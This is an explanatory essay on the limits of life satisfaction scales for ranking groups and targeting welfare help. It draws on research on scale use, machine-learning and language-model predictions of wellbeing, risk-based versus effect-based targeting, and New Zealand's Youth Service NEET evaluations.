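In an imaginary district called North, half the residents answer 4 and half answer 9. In another, called South, everyone answers 6. If the two steps between 4 and 6 are really worth 1.25 points each instead of 1, and the three steps between 6 and 9 are worth 0.8 each, then an answer of 4 is still worth 4, but a 6 is worth 6.5 and a 9 is worth 8.9.

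| District | Answers | Average with equal steps | Average with stretched steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Half 4, half 9 | 6.5 | 6.45 |
| South | All 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

South now ranks above North, even though nobody has changed their answer and a higher answer still means a better life. A ranking stays the same however the points on the scale are spaced only if one district has at least as large a share of people above every point. Here North has a larger share above 6 and South has a larger share above 4, so the ranking depends on how far apart the points are.

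Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that real data will probably never meet the conditions for safely ranking groups by average happiness. Each survey answer covers a range of feeling, and analysts do not know how people are distributed within it. Analysts often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but then the ranking is secure only if both curves have exactly the same spread. If the spreads differ, an analyst can reverse the ranking by assuming a skewed curve with a long upper tail (a log-normal distribution), which fits the answers equally well. Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

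Some well-known findings depend on the choice of curve. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang show that this choice affects whether Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods, appears to have made people happier. It also affects whether men appear to have become happier relative to women, and whether the data support the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries can grow richer without growing happier.

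*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) offers a partial solution. Under suitable conditions, a regression can still reveal an average of a service's effects on people's underlying happiness, even though nobody can rank groups by their average happiness. A government might therefore learn that a service helps people without learning which region is happiest. Kaiser and Lepinteur also mention comparing medians. Stretching the scale never changes who is in the middle, so the ranking of medians stays the same. But a service that aimed to raise the median could ignore the most miserable people, because no change in their happiness would affect the median unless it lifted them past it.

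### How far do people really stretch the scale?

Kaiser and Lepinteur accept that reversals are possible and ask how much stretching they require. Their method starts by splitting any estimated effect into the separate steps of the scale:

effect on the average = the sum, over all steps, of (length of the step × effect on the share of people who score above it).

If the effect on the share has the same sign at every step, no stretching can reverse the result. If the signs differ, stretching can reverse it, because effects at longer steps can outweigh those at shorter ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven the steps are with a number, C, which is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when one step covers the whole scale. The stretch that reversed the order of the two districts has a C of only about 0.05.

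To find realistic values of C, they surveyed 1,127 British and American adults in April 2026. After answering the life satisfaction question, respondents moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. In one, people rated their height or weight on a scale and then gave the actual figure.

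People therefore come fairly close to using equal steps, but not close enough to settle the ranking of North and South. Published findings are more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur rebuilt 1,610 regressions from 73 papers in leading economics journals, with 28,522 separate estimates. Some stretching of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but stretching of a realistic size could reverse only about 25%, many of which were already weak results. Realistic stretching reversed almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Findings from natural experiments, where chance or a policy change decides who is affected, were also harder to reverse. In the same journals, results about trust and attitudes to risk were somewhat easier to reverse than results about wellbeing.

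The sizes of effects are much less certain than their signs. In the studies that included both unemployment and income, the loss from unemployment was two to five times the gain from multiplying income by about 2.7 (a one-unit rise in its logarithm), depending on which realistic spacing one assumed between the steps of the scale. In American data, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for unemployment if the steps are equal. If the spacing varies within realistic limits, that figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000.

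A benefits office that ranks help by its gain per pound relies on these sizes. An error of this kind would not erase therapy's twenty-to-one advantage over the widower's grant, because the realistic range for unemployment and income spans a factor of only two and a half. But whether an applicant with a predicted gain just above the cut-off got help could depend on the assumed distance between a 6 and a 7.

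### Is one person's 7 another person's 5?

Even if everyone spaced the numbers evenly, people might use different parts of the scale. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures such differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. The method separates where people centre their answers from how widely they spread them. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics.

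The two habits affect a service differently. A person's answer can be written as a + b × w, where w is their underlying wellbeing, a sets where their answers centre and b sets how widely they spread. If help raises w from w₀ to w₁, the reported gain is b × (w₁ − w₀). The centre cancels out, so always answering a point too low doesn't change the reported gain, but the spread still affects it. If one client uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and another uses only 4 to 9, the same improvement in their lives will look twice as large in the first client's answers. If some social groups use a wider range than others, a model trained on the answers will predict larger gains for those groups and direct help to them.

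Kaiser and Lepinteur found little of this pattern in their own data. People with more education and people who identified as white used slightly more even steps, but personal characteristics together explained less than 6% of the differences. The two results do not really conflict, because the evenness of a person's steps is separate from the centre and width of their answers. The evidence on centre and width is also fairly new. Kaiser reviewed that work for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, praising the method as a major innovation and asking for more diverse and reliable samples. Calibration questions would lengthen every survey, and a benefits office would have to trust its clients to answer them carefully.

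Some respondents simplify the scale instead, using only a few round values. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this habit has a large effect on results and that education predicts it more strongly than income does. The habit has led researchers to consistently underestimate how much income adds to wellbeing. If that is right, the widower's £8,000 grant would have been worth more than the 0.14 points in the calculation, and the underestimate was part of the reason the office refused him.

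*The comparability of subjective scales* offers a general reply to worries about comparing different people's scores. It proposes that respondents want the researcher to understand them, so they interpret the numbers as they expect others to, much as two people who have lost each other in a town both head for the obvious meeting place. If most people reason this way, their answers will be comparable without anyone having arranged it. This makes it plausible that averages for large, similar groups are comparable. The argument is weaker for someone whose idea of the obvious reading differs from the majority's, such as a recent immigrant.

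### When a 7 changes its meaning

A person's own scale can change too. A question on an online forum, *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, describes someone who rates her life 8 out of 10, then has an experience that convinces her life can be far better than she had imagined. She now rates her life 8 out of 50. Her life is no worse, but if she converted the new rating to the survey's 10-point scale, she would answer 2. The economist Mark Fabian, whose work Kaiser and Lepinteur cite, calls this scale norming.

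Norming can also hide a decline. A man who becomes disabled might lower his idea of the best life open to him and go back to answering 7, although he would say, if asked, that he was better off before. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether this is norming or adaptation, in which people in lasting hardship adjust their expectations and report more satisfaction. One possible check is to ask people to rate their past and present lives at the same time and on the same scale, though people can misremember their past.

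Trials with a comparison group solve only part of the problem. If the whole country revises its idea of a good life after a recession, people with and without help will revise theirs alike, and the difference between the two groups will still be accurate. But the help itself may change how people use the scale. A training course that introduces cleaners to people with interesting and well-paid careers could improve the cleaners' prospects while lowering their scores, because they now have a higher idea of what a 10 would be. If an office retrained its model on those scores, the model would stop offering the course.

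Job satisfaction scores predict who later leaves a job, and they would not do so as regularly if the meaning of the numbers drifted quickly and at random. But this evidence describes whole samples, so a drift confined to people whose lives had just changed a great deal would barely show up in it. Many of a benefits office's clients are in that group.

### What a single score leaves out

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts an assumption behind all the objections so far, that there is one underlying quantity for the score to track. She thinks wellbeing has no single meaning that suits every purpose. A doctor treating a patient, a social worker placing a child and a finance ministry drawing up a budget are concerned with different aspects of how lives go, so they need different measures.

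Barrington-Leigh's proposal to derive weights from life satisfaction data leaves respondents to weigh these aspects against one another. But people value things that do not make them more satisfied. A woman who looks after her father through his dementia may be exhausted and answer 4, yet she might still refuse an offer to put him in a home. An office trying to maximise her score would keep making the offer. People can also be worse off without knowing it. If the office underpays a pensioner by £20 a week and she never finds out, her answer will not reveal the mistake.

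Asking several questions reduces the problem. The carer might score highly on the British question about whether her activities feel worthwhile. But an optimising system needs a single quantity to maximise, so someone would have to decide how to weigh a worthwhile life against a satisfied one. New Zealand's separate domains avoided that decision, but they would not give software a way to choose between options that improve different domains.

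### From national averages to single clients

Random errors largely cancel in an average, and the reliability figure shows how much this helps. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and that 41% of their variance is noise. The noise in one answer then has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.41, or about 1.3 points. In a survey of 10,000 people, it adds only about 0.013 points of uncertainty to the average, which is negligible. In an interview with one client, the noise does not cancel, and if it follows a bell curve, about one client in eight will give an answer at least two points from their usual level.

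This matters most when an office picks out people with low scores. Some of them really are miserable, and others were having a bad day. If the average is 7 and a client answers 3, the best forecast of her next answer, assuming nothing else changes, is

7 + 0.59 × (3 − 7) = 4.6.

An office that gave therapy to everyone who answered 3 would therefore see their scores rise by 1.6 points on average even if the therapy did nothing. This rise, which statisticians call regression to the mean, is more than four times the 0.36 points the office expected from the therapy. The office could detect the problem by tracking a comparison group of similar people who received no help, because their scores would rise too.

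Small effects are also hard to detect in noisy answers. In the imaginary office, coaching raised the average client's score by 0.09 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need to follow about 7,500 clients with coaching and 7,500 without. Therapy has a larger effect, so the office would need only about 500 in each group. A national agency could run both studies, but a town's benefits office would struggle to find enough clients for the coaching one. Any office that wanted separate estimates for single parents, or for widowers over 60, would have to divide its sample further.

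Unlike random errors, lasting errors remain however many answers are collected. Suppose that older people habitually answer half a point higher than younger people whose lives are going equally well. The national average can still show correctly whether the country is improving, provided that the mix of ages stays about the same, because the error is there every year. But an office that ranks a 70-year-old against a 30-year-old will overstate how well the older person is doing relative to the younger one in every such comparison.

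### Can a machine predict the score?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so an agency might prefer to estimate people's satisfaction from information it already has. Oparina and colleagues tested how well this works by training several methods on 80% of each national sample and using them to predict the answers of the remaining 20%. The best method was gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. With the standard facts about each person, it explained 13% to 14% of the variation in answers. With everything else in the surveys added, which meant about 450 variables in Germany and Britain, the figure rose to between 24% and 32%. Ordinary regression explained 22% to 28% with the same information, so adding information improved the predictions much more than using a more sophisticated method.

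Oparina and colleagues conclude that current survey data allow a model to explain at most about 30% of the variation in life satisfaction, roughly half of what the reliability figure makes possible in principle. This reduces prediction errors only modestly. If an office knew nothing about its clients and guessed the average for all of them, its errors would have a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that explains 30% of the variation would reduce this to about 1.7, and a model using only the standard facts, which are closer to what a benefits office has on file, would reduce it to about 1.9.

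Much of the extra accuracy came from information that an office deciding on housing grants, for example, would not normally hold and has no obvious legitimate reason to ask for. Personality was among the most important predictors in both countries where it was measured, and in Britain a tendency to worry a lot was in the top three.

Other studies report much better results. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), the best model reached an accuracy of 93.8%, and its developers put it on a public server for anyone to use. Accuracy here is the share of people the model puts in the right category, and it can be misleading when one category is much larger than the others. If 90% of people are satisfied, a program that calls everyone satisfied is right 90% of the time but never finds an unhappy person. The study also reports a macro F1 score, which combines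 missed cases and false alarms and counts each category equally regardless of size, of only 73%. For a service that wants to find people in trouble, the F1 score on the smaller category matters most, and it would be around 50% if there were two categories and the model did nearly perfectly on the larger one.

Before large language models, researchers hoped to measure wellbeing from social media posts. In 2020 Kokil Jaidka and colleagues compared about 1.5 billion tweets with a Gallup telephone survey in 1,208 American counties. Counting cheerful and gloomy words gave inconsistent results, partly because people in different regions and classes use the same words differently. Removing just three very common words improved the estimates noticeably. Programs trained on the survey data to recognise language associated with high wellbeing did better, and their estimates had a correlation of up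 to 0.64 with the survey. But these estimates were for whole counties, where individual quirks had averaged out, and training the programs still required a survey.

### What language models get wrong

Language models might be able to estimate people's life satisfaction without a survey, because they have been trained on a vast amount of writing about what makes people happy. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested this on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries who had taken part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers wrote a short profile of each person from up to 46 facts and attitudes, including age, education, work, health, country and how free the person felt. They then asked four models to predict each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, without showing them anyone's real answer.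 For comparison, they fitted ordinary regressions to 80% of the real answers and tested all the methods on the rest.

The regressions were wrong by 1.37 points on average and the language models by 1.57 to 1.80, which isn't surprising because the regressions learned from the same survey. All the methods were most accurate for people who answered between 6 and 8 and least accurate at the extremes, particularly for people who answered 4 or less. This pattern was stronger in the language models, and it is more troubling than their larger average error because people with low scores are the ones a welfare service most needs to find.

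The models also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access. After adjustment for personal circumstances, national averages in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models put most countries within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and the very low satisfaction of Ethiopians and Zimbabweans. They also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and personal freedom. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models repeat what people commonly write about happiness, which emphasises education, instead of what surveys find.

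An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave the models made-up research papers in which one absurd activity, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. They then asked about activities whose wording fell between the two. Three of the four models changed their predictions smoothly as the wording moved from one activity to the other, although the papers didn't cover the activities in between. The researchers also told one model that satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than elsewhere. Its errors there shrank, but its predictions for Latin America and other regions changed as well. An agency that corrected a model for one neglected group would need to check how the correction changed its predictions for other groups.

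In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) ran a similar exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, this time testing whether the models reproduce the variety of people's answers. The models' predictions varied too little. Within income groups, real answers had a standard deviation of 2.17 points, while the predictions had one of between 0.86 and 1.64, or 24% to 60% less. The models did get much of the social pattern right, predicting higher satisfaction for people with higher incomes and more varied answers among the poor and the unemployed. That could help a survey agency decide where to send its interviewers.

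Ordinary regression also narrowed the range of scores in Powdthavee's comparison, so the problem is not limited to language models. Any method that gives its single best guess for each person will tend to avoid extremes, because an extreme guess is usually wrong. This could have severe consequences for a service with a fixed threshold. Suppose that the average score is 7, that scores follow a bell curve and that the office offers urgent help to anyone at 3 or below. With the spread of the real answers, about one person in 20 would qualify. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.9, close to that of several of the models, about one in 20,000 would. Powdthavee found that the models broadly recovered which income groups had the most people with very low scores, but often misjudged how many there were.

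Better models may reduce some of these errors, but they cannot use information they aren't given. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that divorce, bereavement and trauma strongly affect people's lives but rarely appear in standard questionnaires, so regressions miss them too. If a client's marriage is breaking up but her age, job, rent and income are the same as last month, a prediction based on those facts will also be the same.

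## Does selecting people by predicted outcomes make them better off?

Even a perfect forecast of whose lives will go badly is not enough to decide whom to help, because it does not show how much the help would change. Agencies often train a model to find the people at highest risk, offer them a place in a programme, and assume that they will also gain the most from it. That is sometimes true, but research from Kenya and New Zealand gives little reason to rely on it.

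### Risk and treatment effect

A hypothetical service tries to keep school leavers out of long-term unemployment and has money for 100 places at $5,000 each. It could offer the places to teenagers in serious trouble or to others whose prospects are only uncertain. In this example, the help makes little difference to those in serious trouble.

| Group of 100 | Risk without help | Risk with help | People spared | Cost per person spared |
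|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in serious trouble | 80% | 78% | 2 | $250,000 |
| Teenagers with uncertain prospects | 40% | 25% | 15 | about $33,000 |

A model that predicts unemployment will rank the teenagers in serious trouble higher, and its predictions will be correct. But the number of people the service spares is

the sum, over everyone it helps, of (risk without help − risk with help),

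and the model estimates only the risk without help.

The pattern in the table is plausible. A teenager with an addiction and nowhere to live may need far more than a weekly meeting with a coach, while one who left school after failing an exam may need little else. Risk is still informative, because a 3% chance of unemployment can fall by at most 3 percentage points. A service can therefore usually leave out people who will almost certainly be fine, but risk is a much weaker guide to who will benefit among everyone else.

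A service may also have a good reason to choose the high-risk group even if that spares fewer people from unemployment. For example, people in that group might otherwise be out of work for ten years, and the others for one. To justify the choice, the service would have to value sparing one high-risk person at least seven and a half times as much as sparing one person in the other group. A minister could defend that judgement in public, but an agency that simply ranks people by risk makes it without stating it.

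Agencies build risk models largely because the models need only records of what happened to people in the past. To estimate a treatment effect, an agency also needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random, and must then wait for the results. To find out who gains most, it must make the comparison for each kind of client.

### Who gained most from cash in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses a trial large enough to compare the two ways of choosing. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. The sum was three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. The researchers later surveyed households in villages with and without the payments, and analysed 4,749 of them. From 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as family size, possessions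 and employment, they predicted each household's consumption per head without the money and how much the money would raise it. They trained each prediction on other households, so a household's own result could not influence how they classified it.

The half of the sample predicted to be poorest consumed 45% less per head than the half predicted to gain most. But the money raised consumption 64% more in the half with the largest predicted gains. Large households and those headed by middle-aged people tended to gain most, while those headed by the young or the old were more often poor. Households that had applied for a loan in the previous year also gained more, which suggests that they had a use for the money and had been short of credit.

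Whether a government should favour the largest gains depends on how much more an extra shilling is worth to a poorer household. On these averages, choosing either half does equal good if a shilling is worth 1.64 times as much to the poorest half. If the value of money falls in proportion to consumption, as the logarithmic link between income and life satisfaction implies, the figure is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, and choosing the poorest half does slightly more good. This rough check suggests that neither crude rule is clearly better and that a government should use both predictions. Haushofer and colleagues made the calculation household by household with a different family of curves, including one about as steep as the logarithm. The best selection always included at least as many of the households with the largest gains as of the poorest. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that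 selecting on deprivation alone is unattractive unless a government's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

Unlike on the other measures, poorer households seemed to gain more on an index of food security, which draws on questions such as how often family members skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to household size. Every household received the same sum, so the gain per person was bound to be smaller in big families, and total food consumption showed the same trade-off as the other measures. Life satisfaction is also measured per person, so a service that used it could have the same problem. The study did not analyse life satisfaction, and it covers one programme in one region. A government with several programmes could give cash to those who can make the most of it and use another programme to remove whatever holds back the poorest.

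The result also depended on the statistical method. Ordinary regression, which analysts have long used for targeting, selected households that it wrongly predicted would gain a lot. An agency with weak evidence might therefore do worse by targeting by estimated effect than by risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tests this possibility by systematically removing data from randomised trials to bias the estimates of who gains. Where targeting by effect worked at all, targeting by risk did better only if a government gave relatively extreme extra weight to high-risk people. In some settings, though, targeting by risk did at least as well even with all the data.

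### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against selecting people by predicted outcomes. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes software that only applies an existing benefits rule. They found 47 possible examples among 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for setting bail, hiring staff, granting loans and finding students who may drop out.

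Wang and colleagues' first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. One student may be very likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and another because he is failing his courses. A tutor can help only the second student, but the model may give both the same score. In defence of prediction, Jon Kleinberg and others point out that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no social problem like this. An offer of help is meant to change the outcome that the model predicts, so the agency needs to know what effect the offer will have.

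A model can also underestimate people's risk if they were already getting help when the data was collected. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned to rate asthma patients as less likely than others to return to hospital. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A youth service could make the same mistake if it retrained its model on data from years when it was already coaching people. If the coaching worked, the teenagers who most needed it would look low-risk in the records, and the model would stop recommending them.

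Another objection is that a model may predict something other than what it is meant to find. The company Optum sold a tool meant to find patients with great medical needs, but it predicted their healthcare costs. Because access to care is unequal, a sick person may have low costs. Wang and colleagues add that errors in a proxy matter more in decisions about one person than in studies of groups, which is also true of errors in life satisfaction scores.

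These objections apply to some designs more than others. The imaginary benefits office ranks applicants by how much help would raise their scores, so it does consider the effect of its decisions. Wang and colleagues accept that such methods exist, but point out that they require experiments, more data and sometimes years of waiting, which removes much of the promised convenience. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) introduces a working paper that similarly urges researchers to study the whole intervention and stop treating prediction as an isolated task.

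Old-fashioned rules also have faults, because governments often adopt them with vague goals and never test whether they work. Wang and colleagues take this criticism from supporters of prediction and answer that nothing prevents a government from testing its rules. In 2023 they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", so that developers would have to justify each use. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they instead write that the approach fails "on its own terms". That claim is easier to check, because an agency that promises to help people by selecting them can find out whether it does.

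### How a benefit forecast came to stand for a good life

New Zealand has spent more than a decade selecting people for help partly by what they are likely to cost the government. In 2011 an advisory panel, the Welfare Working Group, recommended that the government manage benefits much as an insurer manages claims. Actuaries then estimated that people in the benefit system would cost about $78 billion in future payments over their working lives. Ministers treated this sum as a liability. An agency's early spending on the people with the highest forecast costs would count as an investment if they later claimed less. Bill English, as finance minister and then prime minister, extended the idea to other social services under the name "social investment".

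The Labour-led government that took office in 2017 gave the benefit liability less prominence, and in 2020 it renamed the Social Investment Agency the Social Wellbeing Agency. The next government restored the old name in 2024 and, in its 2025 budget, set up a Social Investment Fund of $190 million over four years. The fund buys services, mostly from community organisations, and tracks their results. Early contracts included help for autistic children and a programme to reduce truancy and youth offending. The government therefore considers much more than benefit costs, but it keeps the principle of using data to decide where early spending will pay off.

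Benefit costs were an obvious place to start because the social development ministry already held records that covered every claimant and went back many years. A total in dollars also let officials compare a literacy course with a drug clinic, which the separate domains of the Living Standards Framework did not, and gave finance ministers a reason to pay for prevention. Forecast benefit costs are also somewhat related to wellbeing, since people who spend years on a benefit are often poor, ill or out of work, and unemployment in particular is associated with low life satisfaction.

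A high forecast cost is therefore a reasonable sign that someone may be in difficulty, but a fall in the forecast is much weaker evidence that the person is doing better. The forecast falls when a claimant finds a good job, but also when she emigrates, goes to prison, gives up on the paperwork or moves in with a partner who earns. It rises when a disabled man claims a benefit he is entitled to, even though the extra income would probably improve his life.

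### Youth Service NEET

Since 2012 New Zealand has run Youth Service NEET, a voluntary coaching programme for 16- and 17-year-olds, and some 15-year-olds, who have left school or might leave. NEET stands for "not in education, employment or training". Community organisations provide the coaching under contract to the Ministry of Social Development. A coach draws up a plan with each participant and helps with obstacles, from a missing driving licence to drug use. The ministry's report *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025) is the fullest account of the programme's results.

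The ministry rates teenagers with a statistical model that uses their age, gender, school, exam results, family history of benefit receipt and, until 2025, any involvement with the child protection agency. The ministry describes the model's target both as the expected time on a benefit at 18 and 19 and as the chance of spending more than three months on a main benefit by age 19. The 2020 version was fairly accurate. Given one school leaver who had the target outcome and one who did not, it would rate the first as higher risk 79% of the time.

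The ministry acknowledges that it uses time on a benefit as a proxy for being NEET because it does not hold data on time in work or study. Being NEET is itself only a rough sign that a young person's life is going badly. The category includes both a girl who spends a year nursing her grandmother and a boy who stays in bed all day because he is depressed.

The model only partly determines who gets help. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *How our Youth Service NEET works*, an automated system passes on the contact details of the early school leavers with the highest predicted need, and a youth worker then asks whether they want support. But most referrals come from the coaching organisations, which look for teenagers in schools and neighbourhoods and then ask the ministry for a rating. For these teenagers, the model is mainly used to decide whether they can have a coach. As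 in the imaginary benefits office, a prediction about a person can determine whether that person gets help. But this model predicts whether teenagers will receive benefits, not their wellbeing or how much coaching would help them, and those with a low rating lose the chance of a coach but don't lose any income.

The ministry's seven stated goals for the programme include improving participants' wellbeing, helping them feel supported in their aspirations and giving them a good experience of the service. The other goals concern study, qualifications, plans for the future and staying off benefits.

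### From the 2016 evaluation to sharper targeting

Programmes of this kind tend to look successful in their own records. A 2008 evaluation of the predecessor, the Youth Transition Service, reported that 61% of participants left with a positive outcome, such as a job or a course. When Treasury researchers later compared participants with similar teenagers who had not taken part, they found effects close to zero or slightly negative. Many of the 61% would probably have had a positive outcome without the service.

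Dixon and Crichton's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service* (2016) compared 9,294 participants in Youth Service NEET with a matched group drawn from 79,374 other young people. Malatest International's *NEET (not in education, employment or training) Trial services evaluation* (2019) summarises the results. When participants left the programme, their rate of participation in education and training was nine percentage points higher than the comparison group's. The gap shrank to four points at 12 months and was no longer statistically significant at 18 months. Two years after enrolling, 31% of participants were on a benefit, against 27% of the comparison group.

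This was a poor result for a programme that selects people by their risk of going on a benefit. But it was an average across all participants. Low-risk teenagers gained little, and only those at highest risk appeared to benefit as intended. So when the ministry decided to concentrate on high-risk teenagers, it had some evidence that the programme helped them more, as well as a concern for their need.

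The ministry first tried more intensive support with three coaching teams. Coaches had fewer clients and a flexible fund for things such as food and driving lessons. Two of the teams rated participants' overall wellbeing, emotional wellbeing, hope, family relationships and other aspects of their lives, and many of the ratings improved. Every young person the evaluators interviewed described some benefit. But the trial had no comparison group, and teenagers often join when things are at their worst, so some would have improved without a coach. The evaluator, Malatest International, acknowledges that its evaluation cannot show whether the new approach did more for wellbeing than the usual one. The coaching teams also reported that the ministry's risk ratings did not match their own view of who was in trouble.

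In April 2020 the ministry limited the programme to teenagers with high or very high ratings. Over the previous three months, 3,100 participants had left because they did not meet the new conditions. The average caseload fell from 43 per coach to 20. The number of teenagers joining fell from about 6,600 a year in 2017–19 to about 2,600, and the new participants had many more problems. The share without any qualification rose from 38% to 63%, and the share with a referral to mental health services rose from 38% to 54%. The cost per participant rose from $2,154 to $5,195, mainly because each coach had fewer clients and partly because of inflation.

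### What the 2025 evaluation found

For the 2025 evaluation, the ministry's analyst again matched participants with similar young people who had not joined, this time over a longer period and with linked records for the whole population. The table gives the differences over the two years after joining, with 95% margins of error.

| Year of joining | Weeks in education, work or training | Weeks on a main benefit |
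|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | 3.0 fewer (±1.3) | 3.0 more (±0.8) |
| 2017–20 | 3.2 fewer (±1.3) | 2.8 more (±0.9) |
| 2021–22 | 4.0 fewer (±3.0) | 3.6 more (±2.2) |

Over two years, the programme did not increase the time participants spent in education, work or training in any of the three periods. The sharper targeting of 2020 reached more disadvantaged people, at more than twice the cost per person, but did not improve the effect. When the analyst grouped participants by contract, the loss of time in education, work or training grew from 4.2 weeks under the 2018–19 contracts to 6.4 weeks under the new ones, though the later period included the pandemic.

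The results by risk rating support the ministry's choice more. Among people who joined in 2017–20, those with high ratings spent 2.6 fewer weeks in education, work or training than their comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with low and very low ratings each spent 4.6 fewer weeks, so excluding the low-rated teenagers was reasonable on this evidence. But no group showed a gain over two years, so the ministry could not show that the programme, as it then ran, worked for any group by this measure. The evaluation describes the pattern as weak, and many participants had no rating on record.

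Qualifications were the main exception. Participants who joined in 2017–20 were about a tenth of a level ahead of their comparison group after one year, on a scale that runs from school certificates at level 1 to doctorates at level 10. Those who joined in 2013–16 also had a small lead at first, but after six years they were about a tenth of a level behind.

The Ministry of Social Development's public summary, *Youth Service NEET impact evaluation*, describes the effects as "mixed" and considers it too early to judge the longer-term results of the 2020 changes. The caution about the long term is fair, but the tables in the full evaluation offer little support for the summary's claim that participants after 2020 were more likely to have a job in their first six months. For people who joined in 2021–22, the tables show 0.2 fewer weeks in work, a difference well within the margin of error.

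The evaluation did not measure whether participants' wellbeing improved by their own account, whether they felt supported or whether they had a good experience. A teenager who became much less anxious but took no course would count as a failure, and the programme may have helped many such people. A coach might also help a participant claim a benefit she needs and is entitled to, which would make the programme's results look worse.

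Ranking individuals also leads agencies to focus on help they can give to individuals. An official evaluation in 2014 found that participants often waited months to start a course because they had no transport or courses took new students only in February and March. An extra intake in July might have helped some of them more than a coach, but agencies would not have learned this from predictions about individual teenagers.

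### How much of the loss is real?

Participants may have done worse than their matches because they were already in more trouble, even if the coaching helped. Coaches look for teenagers they are worried about, and matching can remove only the differences that appear in the records. A coach may notice that a boy has stopped sleeping or that his father has just left, while the analyst sees only his exam results, address and dealings with public agencies.

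The records contain some evidence of this. A year before joining, about 90% of the 2013–16 participants were in education, work or training, compared with about 92% of their comparison group. If that gap had continued, it would account for roughly two of the three lost weeks. But the gap was about one point two months after participants joined, and had grown to three by the end of the first year. A constant difference between the groups cannot explain that pattern, but troubles that were getting worse when people joined might.

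A related programme takes teenagers who are already on a benefit. The ministry estimates that those who started it in 2012–14 spent about four more weeks in work and nearly seven more in study than their comparison group. Participation is compulsory, so coaches cannot recruit the people who worry them most, which largely removes this source of bias. The contrast between the two programmes is only suggestive, because the teenagers and the rules were different.

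Some people in the comparison groups probably had help from charities or other agencies, but nobody knows how much. This could explain why the programme seemed to add nothing, since it was being compared with other help rather than with no help. It would explain participants doing worse only if the other help worked better than the programme. The pandemic affected both groups, but it may have harmed participants more, because lockdowns prevented coaches from meeting them in person.

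A harmful effect is possible, however. The ministry cites a 2014 review of mentoring programmes by Núria Rodríguez-Planas, which found that early benefits often faded and sometimes turned into harm. In a randomised trial of one American programme, participants were more likely than the control group to commit offences in their mid-twenties. Mentors may displace relatives who would have stayed in a young person's life for longer, and group activities can bring low-risk teenagers under the influence of high-risk ones. The New Zealand evidence is too weak to establish such harm, but it makes a large gain in time spent in work or study unlikely, because hidden differences between the groups would have had to cancel that gain and also produce an apparent loss.

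### What an evaluation of wellbeing would need

The 2025 evaluation recommends running a randomised trial and recording what support the control group receives. To measure wellbeing too, researchers would have to survey all eligible applicants before any of them met a coach. They would ask about life satisfaction and the aspects of wellbeing that the programme uses in its plans. These come from te whare tapa whā, a Māori model of health that covers physical, mental, spiritual and family wellbeing. Once applicants had agreed to take part, the ministry would draw lots to decide who started at once and who waited. If it drew lots before they agreed, and half of those offered a place declined, the average effect would halve and the study would need four times as many people.

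Someone other than the coach should ask the questions again, perhaps after six months, one year and two years. Participants may want to please a coach they like, and the coaching organisation has a stake in the answers. The researchers would need to work hard to find people who had moved or stopped answering their phones, because those people may well be the unhappiest. Linked records could show jobs, benefits, offending and hospital visits, even for people who never replied.

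The trial would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 points in life satisfaction, with the usual standard deviation of about 2 points, researchers would need roughly 1,600 answers from each group. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce this to about 1,000 per group. If three in ten failed to reply, the trial would need to start with about 2,900 teenagers in total, somewhat more than now join in a year.

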